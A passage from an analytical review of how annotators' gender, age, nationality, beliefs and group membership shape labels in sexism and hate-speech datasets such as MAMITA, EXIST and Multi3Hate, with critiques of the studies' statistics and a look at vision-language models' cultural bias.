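For age, Fersini and colleagues did analyse the label itself. They compared each age group's odds of a "misogynous" answer (the number of "misogynous" answers divided by the number of "not misogynous" ones) with those of volunteers aged 18 to 24. The last column below converts these ratios into percentages, assuming that the youngest group called half of the memes misogynous.

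| Age | Odds compared with ages 18 to 24 | Share labelled misogynous, if the youngest group labelled 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 1.24 | 55% |
| 35–44 | 1.28 | 56% |
| 45–54 | 1.52 | 60% |
| 55–64 | 1.43 | 59% |
| 65 and over | 1.50 | 60% |

Every older group answered "misogynous" more often than the youngest, but the odds of that answer do not rise steadily with age and are nearly the same for the three groups over 44.

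The paper gives the p-value of its overall test for age as 7.10. A p-value is a probability, so it cannot be greater than 1. The number most likely lost its exponent in typesetting, and readers can't tell what the exponent was. The exponent in the gender result, 10⁻⁴³, appears correctly.

The separate p-values for the age groups are possible, but the analysis again appears to treat every answer as independent. With 40 answers per person and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the uncertainty would be 2.2 times as large. The p-value would rise from 0.001 to about 0.14 for ages 35 to 44, and from 0.002 to about 0.16 for 65 and over, so neither would be significant. The other three are printed as 0.000, which is too rounded to correct. The age result is therefore less reliable than the gender result, though its direction is plausible. Arcos and colleagues chose viewers in their 20s and 30s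 for their experiment partly because earlier work had found younger people more tolerant of sexist content.

The analysis of social status avoids this mistake. Volunteers placed themselves on a ten-step ladder, with the people who have the most money and education and the most respected jobs at the top. Fersini and colleagues compared each volunteer's step with their average intensity rating. The correlation was 0.209 (p = 0.0015), so people who placed themselves higher tended to give slightly higher ratings. The squared correlation is 0.04, so status accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in how volunteers ranked on intensity.

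The paper introduces this variable as "Subjective Social Status" but calls it the "Social Sensitivity Score" when it reports the result. The questionnaire also had a separate question about sensitivity to misogyny. The result is almost certainly about status, because the description of the method refers to people's social position.

### The EXIST memes and AI-generated images

The EXIST memes would allow a much better comparison because three women and three men labelled each one, and Plaza and colleagues released every answer with the annotator's gender. But nobody appears to have published an analysis of these answers by gender. Arcos and colleagues showed the memes to an equal number of women and men, but each of their two experiments had only eight viewers, hardly enough to measure a gender difference reliably.

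The tied memes offer a simple test of whether gender affects the labels. Six annotators can split three to three in 20 ways, and in two of these all three women are on one side and all three men on the other. If gender made no difference, about a tenth of the 614 tied training memes, or 61, would split exactly by gender. A much higher count would mean that women and men systematically disagree about these memes. Anyone with the published file could do this count without assuming how many ratings each person gave.

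The closest study that uses images is *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), in which 637 annotators judged 1,000 AI-generated pictures together with the prompts that produced them. These are not memes, because the text is an instruction to the image generator, not a caption. Annotators rated how harmful they personally found each pair and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

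A woman had a 55 percent probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a man, where 50 percent would mean no difference. For harm to others, the probability was 52 percent, so women and men differed less when they estimated other people's reactions than when they gave their own. The largest gap between ethnic groups was slightly bigger than the gender gap, at 57 percent for personal harm.

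Rastogi and colleagues also simulated a typical safety check, in which five people rate each picture and their average rating determines whether it is considered safe. In each category of harm, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 more pictures than panels of men, or 2 to 6 percent of the 250 to 450 pictures in the category. The women's panels also flagged most of the pictures that the men's panels flagged.

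Women also agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with men. Rastogi and colleagues divided agreement within a group by agreement between that group and everyone else, and the ratio for women was 1.04. Even these small differences may be larger than they would be for ordinary pictures, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that had divided earlier annotators.

### Studies of text

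Text studies are more common, but their results may not carry over to memes, where annotators also have to interpret a picture.

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest of these studies, *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, and found almost no effect of gender, although they didn't include hate speech. Their four tasks were rating the emotions in headlines, rating how similar two words are, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and judging whether a writer believes a statement. They tested each difference by randomly shuffling the gender labels among the annotators, up to 10,000 times, and counting how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones.

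This method moves people between groups along with all their ratings, so it avoids the problem with MAMITA's t-test. In the headline study, three men and three women rated a thousand headlines, and the men seemed to use ratings near zero much more often. But six people can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, and many of the shuffled groups differed just as much. One or two people with unusual habits could have produced the pattern. That is far less likely with MAMITA's 226 volunteers, but the same test would be a better check than any assumed correlation.

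Biester and colleagues found a significant difference between women and men only in judging whether texts were positive or negative, where men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often. They also found no evidence that women agreed more with other women than with men. They warn against applying these results to hate speech, since people in the group under attack may read it differently from everyone else.

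For *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, researchers asked 40 women and 40 men to judge how hateful the statements in *FEMHATE*, a dataset of 400 German statements about women, were. They found that the two groups agreed on the extreme cases. Biester and colleagues cite the study as evidence that identity affects hate speech labels, while Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, cite it as evidence that women and men judge consistently. Both could be partly right, because women and men could agree on the extreme statements and still disagree on milder ones.

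Hettiachchi and colleagues found a gender difference in yes-or-no labels. They asked 65 men and 44 women in the United States to label tweets sent to public figures. In the first task, each person judged whether each of 15 tweets was hate speech. Women said yes to 42.4 percent on average and men to 31.4 percent (p < 0.01). The test used one percentage per person, so it counted each person only once. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen woman labelled a larger share of tweets as hate speech than a randomly chosen man about 65 percent of the time.

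The women's labels were no closer to the experts' labels than the men's were. So some of the additional tweets that the women labelled as hate speech must have been ones the experts considered harmless.

In a second task, the same people labelled 15 other tweets, choosing among five types of hate speech and "not hate speech". Women's and men's answers did not differ significantly, but the wording of the question changed the answers of the whole group. Of all answers, 36 percent were "hate speech" in the first task and 59 percent were one of the five types in the second, although the experts had labelled a similar share of the tweets hateful in both. That increase of 23 points is about twice the gender gap in the first task. Listing the types may have helped people notice more hate speech, or offering five hateful answers and only one "not hate speech" answer may have nudged them towards the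 hateful ones.

### The EXIST tweets

EXIST also has a dataset of tweets. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) first compared women's and men's labels for these tweets using an ordinary regression, which treats every label as independent. In that analysis, women were slightly but significantly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist.

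They then used a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some tweets being more obviously sexist than others and some people answering "sexist" more readily than others. Gender was no longer significant, because the first analysis had badly underestimated the uncertainty. The estimate hardly changed, with women's odds of answering "sexist" about 1.02 times men's in the first analysis and 1.06 times in the second. MAMITA's test also underestimates the uncertainty, but its gender gap is large enough to remain significant after a correction.

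As further evidence, Mohammadi and colleagues cite that the women's majority label matched the men's for 74 percent of tweets. This figure alone does not show that gender is unimportant, because small groups often disagree by chance. It would need to be compared with the agreement between two randomly formed groups of the same size.

Ethnicity, region and education had larger effects in the mixed model. Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds of White annotators of choosing a "sexist" label. Black annotators had 5.50 times the odds of White annotators, although this estimate does not appear to be significant at the 5 percent level in the paper's table. People living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of people living in Europe, and people who had only finished high school had 0.63 times the odds of people with a bachelor's degree.

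The high figure for Black annotators seems to contradict the results of Tahaei and Bergler (2024), who simply counted labels in *Analysis of Annotator Demographics in Sexism Detection*. Black annotators called 41 percent of the tweets sexist, the lowest share of any ethnic group, and multiracial annotators called 54 percent sexist, the highest. Both results can hold if many of the Black annotators lived in Africa. The mixed model multiplies the effects of ethnicity and region, so the odds for a Black annotator in Africa are 5.50 × 0.06, or about a third of those for a White annotator in Europe with the same gender, age and education. The effect of ethnicity is hard to interpret because it depends so heavily on how the model separates it from region.

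Gender is easier to compare fairly than country in this dataset. According to *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), the organisers divided the annotators into groups of six, and each group labelled its own set of about 57 tweets. Annotators from Poland and Italy may therefore have seen mostly different tweets, while women and men labelled the same ones.

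Tahaei and Bergler also gave a language model the annotators' traits along with the tweets. When the model was given age and gender, its score for recognising sexism rose from 0.78 to 0.81, but its score for recognising the author's intention stayed at 0.48. The improvement may have nothing to do with gender, because the researchers also prepared the tweets differently and repeated each one six times in the training data.

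### How much do annotators' traits explain?

In their abstract, Mohammadi and colleagues attribute 8 percent of the variation in labels to demographic traits, but later they attribute the same 8 percent to demographic traits and random error combined. Neither description seems to match their numbers.

Their model estimates how much labels vary between tweets, annotators and languages. Models of this kind also include a fixed amount of random variation, π²/3 (about 3.29). The four amounts add up to 42.85.

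| Source of variation | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Differences between individual annotators | 5.54 | 13% |
| Differences between languages | 0.30 | 1% |
| Fixed random variation | 3.29 | 8% |

The first three parts make up 92.3 percent of the total, exactly the figure that Mohammadi and colleagues report for the influence of the tweets. So that figure also includes the annotators and the languages. The remaining 8 percent is just the fixed random variation and doesn't measure demographic traits. Their contribution is not in this calculation, and the paper gives no other figure for it.

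The 13 percent for individual annotators is more informative because it measures the differences between people that remain after the model accounts for their gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The raw answers also vary widely. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* reports that one annotator of the English tweets labeled 10.5 percent of them sexist and another 93.0 percent. Some of this range comes from annotators labeling different sets of tweets, and perhaps some from carelessness, but a gender gap of a few points is much smaller.

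### Why the results differ

Women and men differed in how intense they found the misogyny in MAMITA, but they gave similar answers about whether the EXIST tweets were sexist. These results are compatible because the annotators answered different questions. Two people can agree that a meme is misogynous while one finds it mildly annoying and the other vile.

| | Material | Question | Women compared with men | Does the test allow for repeated answers by one person? |
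|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fersini and colleagues | Memes | How intense is the misogyny? | Higher (5.07 and 4.29) | No |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues, first task | Tweets | Is it hate speech? | More often yes (42% and 31%) | Yes |
| Hettiachchi and colleagues, second task | Tweets | Which type of hate speech, if any? | No significant difference | Yes |
| Mohammadi and colleagues, mixed model | Tweets | Is it sexist? | No significant difference | Yes |

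EXIST's broad definition may also reduce the gender gap. Because it includes tweets that report or criticise sexism, an annotator can correctly label a woman's complaint about harassment as sexist without being offended by it. Personal reactions probably matter more in MAMITA, where volunteers rated how strong the misogyny seemed to them. The study of AI-generated images fits this explanation, since the gender gap was wider for personal harm than for harm to other people.

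Pay and instructions could also affect the labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed nine other crowd annotators, who said they worked mainly for the money and usually put the instructions ahead of their own opinions. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because whoever set the task might refuse to pay for it. MAMITA's annotators were unpaid volunteers, so they had no pay to lose. EXIST's annotators were paid, which may have made their answers more alike, but this would not explain the gender gap among the paid annotators in the first tweet task.

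None of these explanations has been tested on memes. Researchers could ask a group of women and men to label a set of memes as misogynous or not, then have the same people rate every meme for intensity, including those they had called harmless. The results would show whether women have a lower threshold for misogyny, a stronger reaction to it, or both.

A yes-or-no comparison could also miss differences in the type of misogyny that people see. *P1SCO* (2026), a text study that isn't about sexism, asked people which social qualities, such as status, trust or conflict, they saw in online comments. Women and men chose different qualities even after the researchers adjusted for how many each person chose. For example, women often chose "other" where men chose "status". The types that volunteers chose in MAMITA could show whether women and men also differ in the type of misogyny they see.

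### How the mix of women and men changes a gold label

Suppose 70 percent of women and 40 percent of men would call a certain meme misogynous, and three annotators label it independently, with the majority deciding. This 30-point gap is larger than any in the studies above, but a single meme could have a gap this large even if the average gap is small.

Two women and one man can reach a "misogynous" majority in two ways. Both women may say yes, whatever the man says, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Or one woman and the man may say yes while the other woman says no, with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.17. The total is 66 percent. The first row of the table gives the same calculation for every mix, and the other rows use smaller gaps.

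| Women who would say yes | Men who would say yes | Three women | Two women, one man | One woman, two men | Three men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 78% | 66% | 50% | 35% |
| 42% | 31% | 39% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| 95% | 90% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

In the first row, the meme would probably be labelled misogynous in a dataset annotated by women and harmless in one annotated by men. Majority vote widens the gap between the groups from 30 points to 43. The second row uses the percentages from the first task of Hettiachchi and colleagues as if they applied to a single meme, and the gap grows from 11 points to about 15. When nearly everybody agrees, as in the last row, the mix of women and men hardly matters. This fits the *FEMHATE* result, in which women and men agreed on the extreme cases.

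Real panels vary in gender as much as the columns of the table do. Only women labelled the text dataset in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, which matches the all-women column. MAMITA's experts worked in panels of two women and one man. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, two men and one woman labelled the comments in each dialect. The researchers required at least one woman in each group because earlier studies suggested that gender could affect the labels, but the two men can always outvote her.

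The women in an all-women panel may also be unusual in other ways. Of the 19 women who labelled the text dataset, 12 answered a survey. All 12 had seen other people targeted by online sexism, and seven had been targets themselves. If their labels differ from those of a mixed panel, the reason could be their experience as much as their gender.

Adding annotators from the same group does not remove the disagreement between women and men. In the first example, using nine women instead of three raises the chance of a "misogynous" label from 78 to 90 percent, while using nine men instead of three lowers it from 35 to 27 percent. The two gold labels become more likely to differ because a larger panel measures its group's opinion more reliably.

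If three-person panels were drawn at random from equal numbers of women and men, the label would be "misogynous" 57 percent of the time on average, but a quarter of the panels would be all women or all men. If MAMI's organisers recruited this way, about 2,750 of the 11,000 released memes had a single-gender panel. Nobody outside the project can identify those memes, because the annotators' gender is unpublished.

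Fixing the mix at three women and three men, as EXIST does, removes this source of chance, but it also makes ties common when women and men disagree. In the first example, a six-person panel would call the meme misogynous 44 percent of the time and harmless 24 percent of the time, and would tie the other 32 percent.

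## Do nationality, beliefs and group membership change the label?

The nationalities of the annotators on a panel can change a gold label, just as the mix of women and men can. Multi3Hate measures the effect of nationality directly, because it has a separate majority label from each of five countries for every meme. The evidence on annotators' beliefs, and on whether they belong to the group under attack, comes mostly from studies of text rather than memes.

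### The same 300 memes in five countries

For Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues produced 300 memes, each in English, German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. They recruited 445 annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, and at least five people in each country labelled each meme.

The American majority called 51 percent of the memes hateful and the Chinese majority 63 percent. That is about 153 and 189 memes, so the two majorities must have labeled at least 36 memes differently. The number is higher if the American majority also called some memes hateful that the Chinese majority found harmless.

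On average, two countries gave the same label to 74 percent of the memes. The United States and India agreed least, on 67 percent, which leaves about 99 memes with opposite labels. Software that perfectly reproduced the American labels would be wrong on about a third of the full set if judged by the Indian majority's labels.

American and Chinese labels matched on only 42 percent of the memes about LGBTQ+ people, below the 50 percent expected if each label were decided by a coin toss. But this category covers only transgender people and uses three of the dataset's 45 picture templates, which is around 20 memes if the templates appear about equally often. With 20 memes, coin tosses would produce eight or fewer matches about a quarter of the time, so the figure doesn't establish that the two countries hold opposite views. It is more clearly below the 74 percent average, although comparing many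 pairs of countries across many categories will turn up some extreme figures.

### How often do randomly mixed groups disagree?

Two groups of five people will sometimes reach different majority labels even if they come from the same country. To find out how much of the disagreement was related to nationality, Bui and colleagues also formed random groups from annotators of all the countries. The majority labels of these mixed groups matched on 79 percent of the memes, compared with 74 percent for the national groups, a statistically significant difference.

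The table shows why mixed groups disagree so often, assuming that everyone on both panels comes from the same population and labels the meme independently.

| People who would call the meme hateful | Chance that most of a five-person panel says hateful | Chance that two such panels give the same label |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 57% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% |

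National groups disagreed on 26 percent of the memes and mixed groups on 21 percent. Nationality therefore adds about five points on average, or 15 of the 300 memes, and about 12 points for the United States and India. Most of the disagreement would have occurred between any two groups of this size.

Five points is probably an underestimate, though. One mixed group may include two Indians and another none, so some of the 21 percent also comes from nationality. Two separate panels from the same country would be a cleaner baseline, and the alphas within each country (0.39 to 0.47) allow a rough estimate of how often they would agree. If votes divide about evenly and opinion varies between memes according to a beta distribution (a common statistical assumption), two such panels of five would agree on 81 to 84 percent of the memes. Nationality would then add seven to ten points, still well under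 half of the total disagreement.

Larger panels would remove most of the accidental disagreement but not the national differences. If 70 percent of a population would call a meme hateful, two panels of five people from that population would give the same majority label 73 percent of the time, while two panels of 25 would do so 97 percent of the time.

### Why American and Indian labels diverged

Bui and colleagues asked seven bicultural annotators to explain the low agreement between the United States and India, and attributed it to cultural factors based on their answers. This is plausible, but people can often think of a cultural reason for a difference once they know about it, and seven people's answers cannot show how many of the 99 or so memes a given reason explains.

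The national groups also differed in age, education and religion, which may explain some of the gap between countries. Comparing Americans and Indians of similar age, education and religion would help separate these effects from nationality, though the matched annotators might no longer be representative of either country.

Translation is another possible cause. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic meme in which someone complains to a partner during an argument. The complaint translates literally as "You made me hate girls." Arabic speakers read it as a harmless exaggeration, close to "you've put me off dating", but in English it sounds like a statement about women. The example comes from machine translation, and a careful human translator might have avoided the problem. Even so, annotators who read different versions of a caption may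 have judged jokes with slightly different meanings.

People from the same country don't necessarily agree, either. Based on the alpha within each Multi3Hate country, two annotators from the same country would agree on only about 70 to 74 percent of the memes, assuming evenly divided votes. The Arabic speakers who annotated for Kmainasi and colleagues agreed much more closely, probably more because of their training than their shared language.

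### Do vision-language models share American judgements?

Bui and colleagues also tested five vision-language models from 2024, varying the language of the memes and prompts. In 42 of 50 settings, the models' answers matched the American labels better than any other country's. If every country had been equally likely to come first, the expected number would have been about ten. The American labels were often the closest match even when the meme and the prompt were in another country's language.

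The 50 settings share the same models and memes, so they are not independent tests. The American labels may also have been slightly easier to match, because annotators in the United States agreed with one another most and their majority votes therefore depended less on chance. By the estimate above, a second American panel would match the first on 84 percent of the memes, compared with 81 percent for a second Mexican panel. A lead of two or three points over Mexico could therefore arise without any American bias in the model. A consistently larger lead would be harder to explain without such bias.

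It is unclear whether newer models still favour American labels. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and several older models on existing meme datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They concluded that the models have a persistent Western bias. However, each dataset had only one set of correct labels, so the test could not show whether a model's labels would match those of Americans or Indians when the two groups disagree about the same meme.

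With English instructions and no examples, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an F1 of 0.76 on the Arabic memes and 0.65 on the English ones, so the scores don't suggest that it works best in English. They are hard to compare, though, because 13 percent of the Arabic memes and 36 percent of the English ones were hateful, and the datasets define hate differently.

The evidence for Western bias is mainly that models did worse after Google Translate had converted the captions into another language. But a model with no cultural preference could also do worse if the translation lost a pun or a sarcastic tone. The Arabic complaint about girls is a better example of the bias, since the English wording resembles sentences that safety training teaches models to flag.

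Wang and colleagues recommend writing the instructions in the meme's own language, but this raised the average F1 of Gemini, the strongest model, only from 0.663 to 0.671. GPT-4o mini's average F1 fell from 0.621 to 0.553, apparently because the model reacted to individual words that can be offensive in the local language even when the meme was harmless. Adding one example of each label made up for the loss.

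A direct test would not require new annotators. Researchers could run current models on the 300 Multi3Hate memes and compare their answers with the five sets of national labels.

### Authoritarian, dominant and neosexist attitudes

Two people of the same nationality, age and gender can have opposite views about feminism. Jiang and colleagues therefore gave their 43 British crowd workers three psychological questionnaires as well as texts to label as sexist or misogynistic.

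One questionnaire measured right-wing authoritarianism, which includes support for tradition and cultural conservatism. Another measured social dominance orientation, the view that some groups naturally rank above others. The third measured hostile neosexism, the belief that feminism has gone too far and now disadvantages men. For each questionnaire, the table compares people who scored high with people who scored in the middle. The odds come from the published regression estimates.

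| High score on | Odds of a "sexist" or "misogynistic" label, compared with a moderate score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 13.6 times | 2.1 to 89 |
| Social dominance | 0.18 times | 0.05 to 0.70 |
| Hostile neosexism | 0.21 times | 0.07 to 0.69 |

Attitudes often associated with the political right had opposite effects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that authoritarianism goes with benevolent sexism. Someone who thinks women deserve special protection may quickly object to a text that insults them, while people high in social dominance or neosexism may see the same insult as a fair description.

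The confidence intervals are very wide, and the pattern for authoritarianism is uneven. People with very high scores had only about twice the odds of people with moderate scores, and that difference was not significant. With 43 people divided among several levels on three scales, a few individuals can strongly affect each estimate.

The regression also measures only how readily people apply the label, not which texts they apply it to. Agreement among these workers was close to chance. If some of them answered "sexist" to nearly everything without reading closely, and happened to have high authoritarianism scores, the result would look much the same.

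*Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier pilot by the same research group, found no significant effect of attitudes. The pilot had 41 British crowd workers label 400 texts. The share of texts a person called sexist had a correlation of 0.08 with authoritarianism and 0.42 with social dominance. The correlation with social dominance was in the opposite direction to the later result, but its p-value was 0.14.

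The pilot is too small to carry much weight against the later study. Its correlations and p-values imply that the attitude tests included only about 14 people. With that many people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. Of the seven characteristics tested, only White ethnicity correlated significantly with labelling (0.51, p = 0.02). If none of the seven had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of at least one significant result.

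### Religious belief in the Arabic tweets

Religious belief seems to affect labels too, but the direction is unclear. Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *ArMIS*, asked three people to label 964 Arabic tweets for misogyny, a term they use to include sexism. One woman described her Islamic beliefs as liberal, another woman described hers as moderate, and the one man described his as conservative. Kappa was lowest between the liberal woman and the conservative man (0.444) and higher between the moderate woman and each of the other two (0.572 and 0.552).

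With one annotator for each position, nobody can separate the effect of belief from that of personal habit. Almanea and Poesio therefore had 32 more people label 11 especially controversial tweets.

| Religious position | Share labelled misogyny by the original three (964 tweets) | Share labelled misogyny by the 32 (11 tweets) | Number of people among the 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 32% | 80% | 5 |
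| Moderate | 46% | 72% | 24 |
| Conservative | 44% | 39% | 3 |

The order reversed, with the liberal woman finding the least misogyny in the full set and the liberals in the larger group finding the most in the controversial tweets. Perhaps the liberal woman was unusually lenient, or the controversial tweets raised different issues from the rest. Many tweets in the collection call women "deficient" in reason and religion, a phrase from a saying attributed to Muhammad. Some conservative annotators may have hesitated to call the phrase misogynistic, but the published counts don't show how they labelled those tweets.

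The result for the 32 people depends heavily on three conservative men. Without them, the difference between 80 and 72 percent is not significant. The p-value of 0.0001 is also too small, for the same reason as in MAMITA's gender comparison. It would rise to about 0.01 if the correlation between one person's answers were 0.1, and to about 0.11 if it were 0.3.

Gender made no significant difference among people with the same religious position. But neither group included conservative women, so the study cannot show whether they would have labelled like the three men.

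### Seventy-six students and 210 sexist jokes

Some researchers think disagreement about sexism reflects conflicts in society more than differences between individuals. *Social or Individual Disagreement?* (Chulvi, Fontanella and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving 76 Spanish psychology students 210 jokes from Twitter that earlier annotators had found prejudiced against women. The students judged whether each joke was sexist, whether it was humorous and how offensive it was. They then answered six questions about hostile neosexism.

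The students called a joke sexist 81 percent of the time. Because one answer was so common, Chulvi and colleagues measured agreement with AC1 instead of kappa. AC1 was 0.63 for all the students, 0.78 for the 12 with the lowest neosexism scores, and 0.66 for a mixed group of 12. The 12 with the highest scores, who were the most critical of feminism, agreed slightly less than the mixed group about which jokes were sexist, with an AC1 of 0.60.

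Students' attitudes also predicted their labels only weakly. Neosexism had a correlation of 0.234 with a tendency not to label the jokes as sexist, so it accounted for about 5.5 percent of the variation in that tendency. When Chulvi and colleagues divided the 76 students into above and below average on each measure, 29 had labelled in a way that did not match their stated attitude.

| Hostile neosexism | Readiness to call the jokes sexist | Students | AC1 |
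|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 26 | 0.84 |
| Low | Low | 17 | 0.38 |
| High | High | 12 | 0.83 |
| High | Low | 21 | 0.49 |

The 17 students in the second row supported feminism but judged many of the jokes not to be sexist, apparently because they found them funny. The 12 in the third row thought feminists exaggerate but recognised old stereotypes about women as sexist. Chulvi and colleagues interpret each row as a social position and attribute the low agreement in two rows to positions that are still forming or changing.

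A simpler explanation is that the agreement scores partly result from how the researchers formed the groups. Students who call nearly every joke sexist will agree with each other whatever their reasons, while students who accept some jokes and reject others have more chances to disagree. The table therefore can't show that the groups with high agreement have a clearer social position.

The main argument that disagreement is social has a similar problem. Chulvi and colleagues drew thousands of random samples of between 3 and 45 students and calculated AC1 for each. The scores varied less among larger samples, but this drop in variation slowed at about 12 students. They conclude that additional annotators bring no new disagreement, as one would expect if everyone belonged to one of a few social groups.

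But larger samples give more stable averages whatever the cause of the disagreement. If each student had a purely personal sense of humour, the spread of AC1 scores would still narrow and the improvement would still slow. A fairer test would be whether two students with the same position agree more often than two with different positions on jokes that were not used to assign the positions. The low-neosexism group offers some support for the social explanation, because its members did agree more, but the high-neosexism group does not.

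The recommendation to use 10 to 12 annotators is still a useful guide for a similar group of students. A more varied population would probably need more annotators, since the students in the study were all in the first year of the same degree.

### Do members of the attacked group see more hate?

In MAMITA, women rated the misogyny in memes as more intense than men did. For text, whether people recognise attacks on their own group more readily than outsiders do depends on the group.

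*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared labels from members of a group with labels from other people on the same posts about that group. Members had a mild tendency to see more hate, though not in every group. The study calls this overestimating hate, which assumes that the outsiders were right, but the same numbers would fit equally well if the outsiders underestimated it.

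In *ModelCitizens* (2025), 828 annotators in the United States judged whether posts would be toxic to the group each post mentioned. Annotators outside these groups rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. Outsiders had to imagine how members would react, and perhaps they expected more offence where public discussion had made them more aware of prejudice. The question they were asked may therefore explain part of the difference from the 2024 results.

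Chulvi and colleagues describe an earlier pilot about Brexit in which three people with an immigrant background and three without one labelled the same tweets. For several tweets, all three in the immigrant group saw racism and hate, while all three in the other group saw neither. These splits are more informative than an average, but with only three people in each group, they could reflect political opinion as much as background.

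Members of a group also disagree among themselves, especially about slurs that some of them have reclaimed as a sign of friendship or pride. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Each annotator labelled 100 posts containing a slur against their own community, and six to nine people labelled each set.

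No alpha was above 0.33. The annotators agreed most about whether a slur was derogatory (alpha of 0.19 to 0.33) and less about whether the speaker was reclaiming it (0.05 to 0.18). When they assumed that the author belonged to the community, alpha for whether to report the post as hate speech was between 0.17 and 0.20. One post mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought the post made no sense.

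Chance and colleagues didn't train the annotators, because they wanted each annotator's own judgement. That may have lowered agreement, as it did in other studies. The study had no annotators from outside the groups, so it can't show whether members label differently from everyone else. But it shows the risk of hiring one Black annotator to represent Black users, or one woman to represent women.

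The author's identity mattered to these annotators, but a meme that has passed through many accounts often gives no hint of its author. For two of the three slurs, annotators were generally less willing to report a post if they assumed that the author was a member of the targeted group. Chance and colleagues compared the annotators' answers with Perspective API, which scores how likely a comment is to attack someone's identity. For posts with the slur against Black people, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if the author was not Black and 0.42 if the author was Black. The tool would therefore probably flag many posts by Black users that the annotators would not report.

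### What demographic categories leave unexplained

An annotator's nationality, religion or gender helps predict the labels of a large group but is little help in predicting one person's next label. In the EXIST tweets, large differences between individuals remained after the model had accounted for demographic traits. In Multi3Hate, even people from the same country would disagree on more than a quarter of the memes.

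Personal experience presumably explains some of the remaining disagreement. In interviews with seven annotators, Chance and colleagues found that people from the same community had different histories with the same slur, which affected how they interpreted it. A form that records only "Black" or "woman" does not record these histories. Disagreement may also come from whether annotators know a particular joke, how strictly they define hateful content, or how much attention they pay.

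Researchers could measure part of this by showing annotators some of the memes again a few weeks later. If people often changed their answers, no list of traits or attitudes could fully predict the labels. If they kept their answers but still disagreed with each other, better questions about their beliefs and experiences might explain more of the disagreement.

Adding one person from each category is a poor way to represent a population. If 70 percent of a group would call a meme hateful, a single member chosen at random will disagree with that majority 30 percent of the time. Even with five randomly chosen members, most of the panel will disagree with it about 16 percent of the time.

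## What changes when every annotator's answer is kept?

For EXIST, Plaza and colleagues recruited crowd annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Six people labelled each meme, a woman and a man from each of three age bands (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over). Six people are too few to represent those groups, but the organisers published every answer, so researchers can see how each panel split, train software on the split and test how well the software predicts it.

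### Where the memes and the answers come from

The organisers searched Google Images for 250 terms that tended to lead to sexist memes, 112 in English and 138 in Spanish, and took the top 100 images for each term. They removed adverts, duplicates and images without text, then picked memes at random while keeping the search terms balanced. The EXIST 2026 version has 3,984 training memes and 1,053 test memes, divided almost evenly between the two languages.

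*I2C-UHU at EXIST 2024* (Carrillo-Casado, Román-Pásaro and colleagues, 2024) lists the contents of each training entry, which include the six answers, the annotators' traits and a code for each annotator. The code lets researchers follow one person across many memes, and so tell whether a meme divides people or an annotator calls nearly everything sexist. Neither the Hateful Memes Challenge nor MAMI allows this.

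Agreement (kappa) on these memes was 0.282 for whether a meme is sexist and about 0.19 for its author's intention. Arcos and colleagues report the least agreement, 0.103, for the category "misogyny and non-sexual violence". This figure is low partly because the category is rare, as it is the majority category for only 51 of the 2,003 memes with a sexist majority.

If EXIST's votes divide about evenly overall and opinion varies between memes according to a beta distribution, its kappa of 0.282 implies that six annotators would be unanimous on about 24 percent of memes and tie on about 16 percent. The estimate is probably close, because the actual share of ties is 15 percent. At least one of the six would therefore disagree with the others on about three quarters of the memes. MAMI's figure is 35 percent, but it had only three annotators per meme. With three annotators chosen at random, EXIST's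 figure would be about 54 percent.

### When "sexist" includes criticism of sexism

Some of the remaining gap may come from EXIST's broad definition of "sexist", which includes memes that condemn sexism. Annotators mark these as "judgemental" and other sexist memes as "direct". In one English meme, the father at a family table gets the biggest fried fish and the mother gets the smallest. Five of the six annotators called it sexist, and four of those five thought its author was condemning the situation. Under MAMI's definition, it would probably be "not misogynous".

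Arcos and colleagues count 405 judgemental memes among the 2,003 that a majority of annotators labelled sexist (20 percent). *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026) counts 446 judgemental and 902 direct memes, which would make the judgemental share 33 percent of those with a clear intention. On either count, software trained on EXIST's "sexist" label would flag many memes that MAMI's annotators were told not to label misogynous.

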